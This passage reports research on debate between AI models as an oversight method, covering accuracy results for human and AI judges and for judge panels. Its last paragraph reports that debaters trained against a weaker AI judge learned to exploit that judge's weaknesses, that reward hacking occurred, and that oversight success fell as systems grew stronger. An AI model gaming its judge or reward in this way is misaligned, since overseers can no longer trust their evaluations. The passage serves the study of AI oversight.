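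Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments, with 507 people, on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic.

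People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser. The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant, but that group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, and a simple test comparing their final scores gives a *p*-value of about 0.24. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that debate can correct false beliefs than that debate leaves people more accurate than a single adviser would.

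Another group's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read a debate, but the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Their accuracy barely changed, to 62.2%, after they then discussed the question with each other. Combining people's separate votes after a debate worked somewhat better, with group decisions right 65.3% of the time when more confident votes counted for more.

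Debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Even before reading a debate, both models were far more accurate than the human judges. On these topics, an organisation that wanted only the right answer would have done better to ask one of the models than a person. The human results are relevant to cases where the debaters know more than any judge that people have reason to trust.

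Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false background beliefs and had them discuss each debate in panels of judges. In panels of three, a judge that alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Requiring a consensus made the panels less accurate. In panels that mixed different models, the pattern was reversed, which is another reason to value judges that make different mistakes.

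Developers can also use a judge's verdicts on debates to train the debaters. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which this method led to less reward hacking than standard training on an AI judge's feedback. In another experiment, Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Such problems are likely to get worse as the gap in ability between judge and debaters widens. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues compared four games that represent different kinds of oversight. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but success fell in all four games as the system became stronger.
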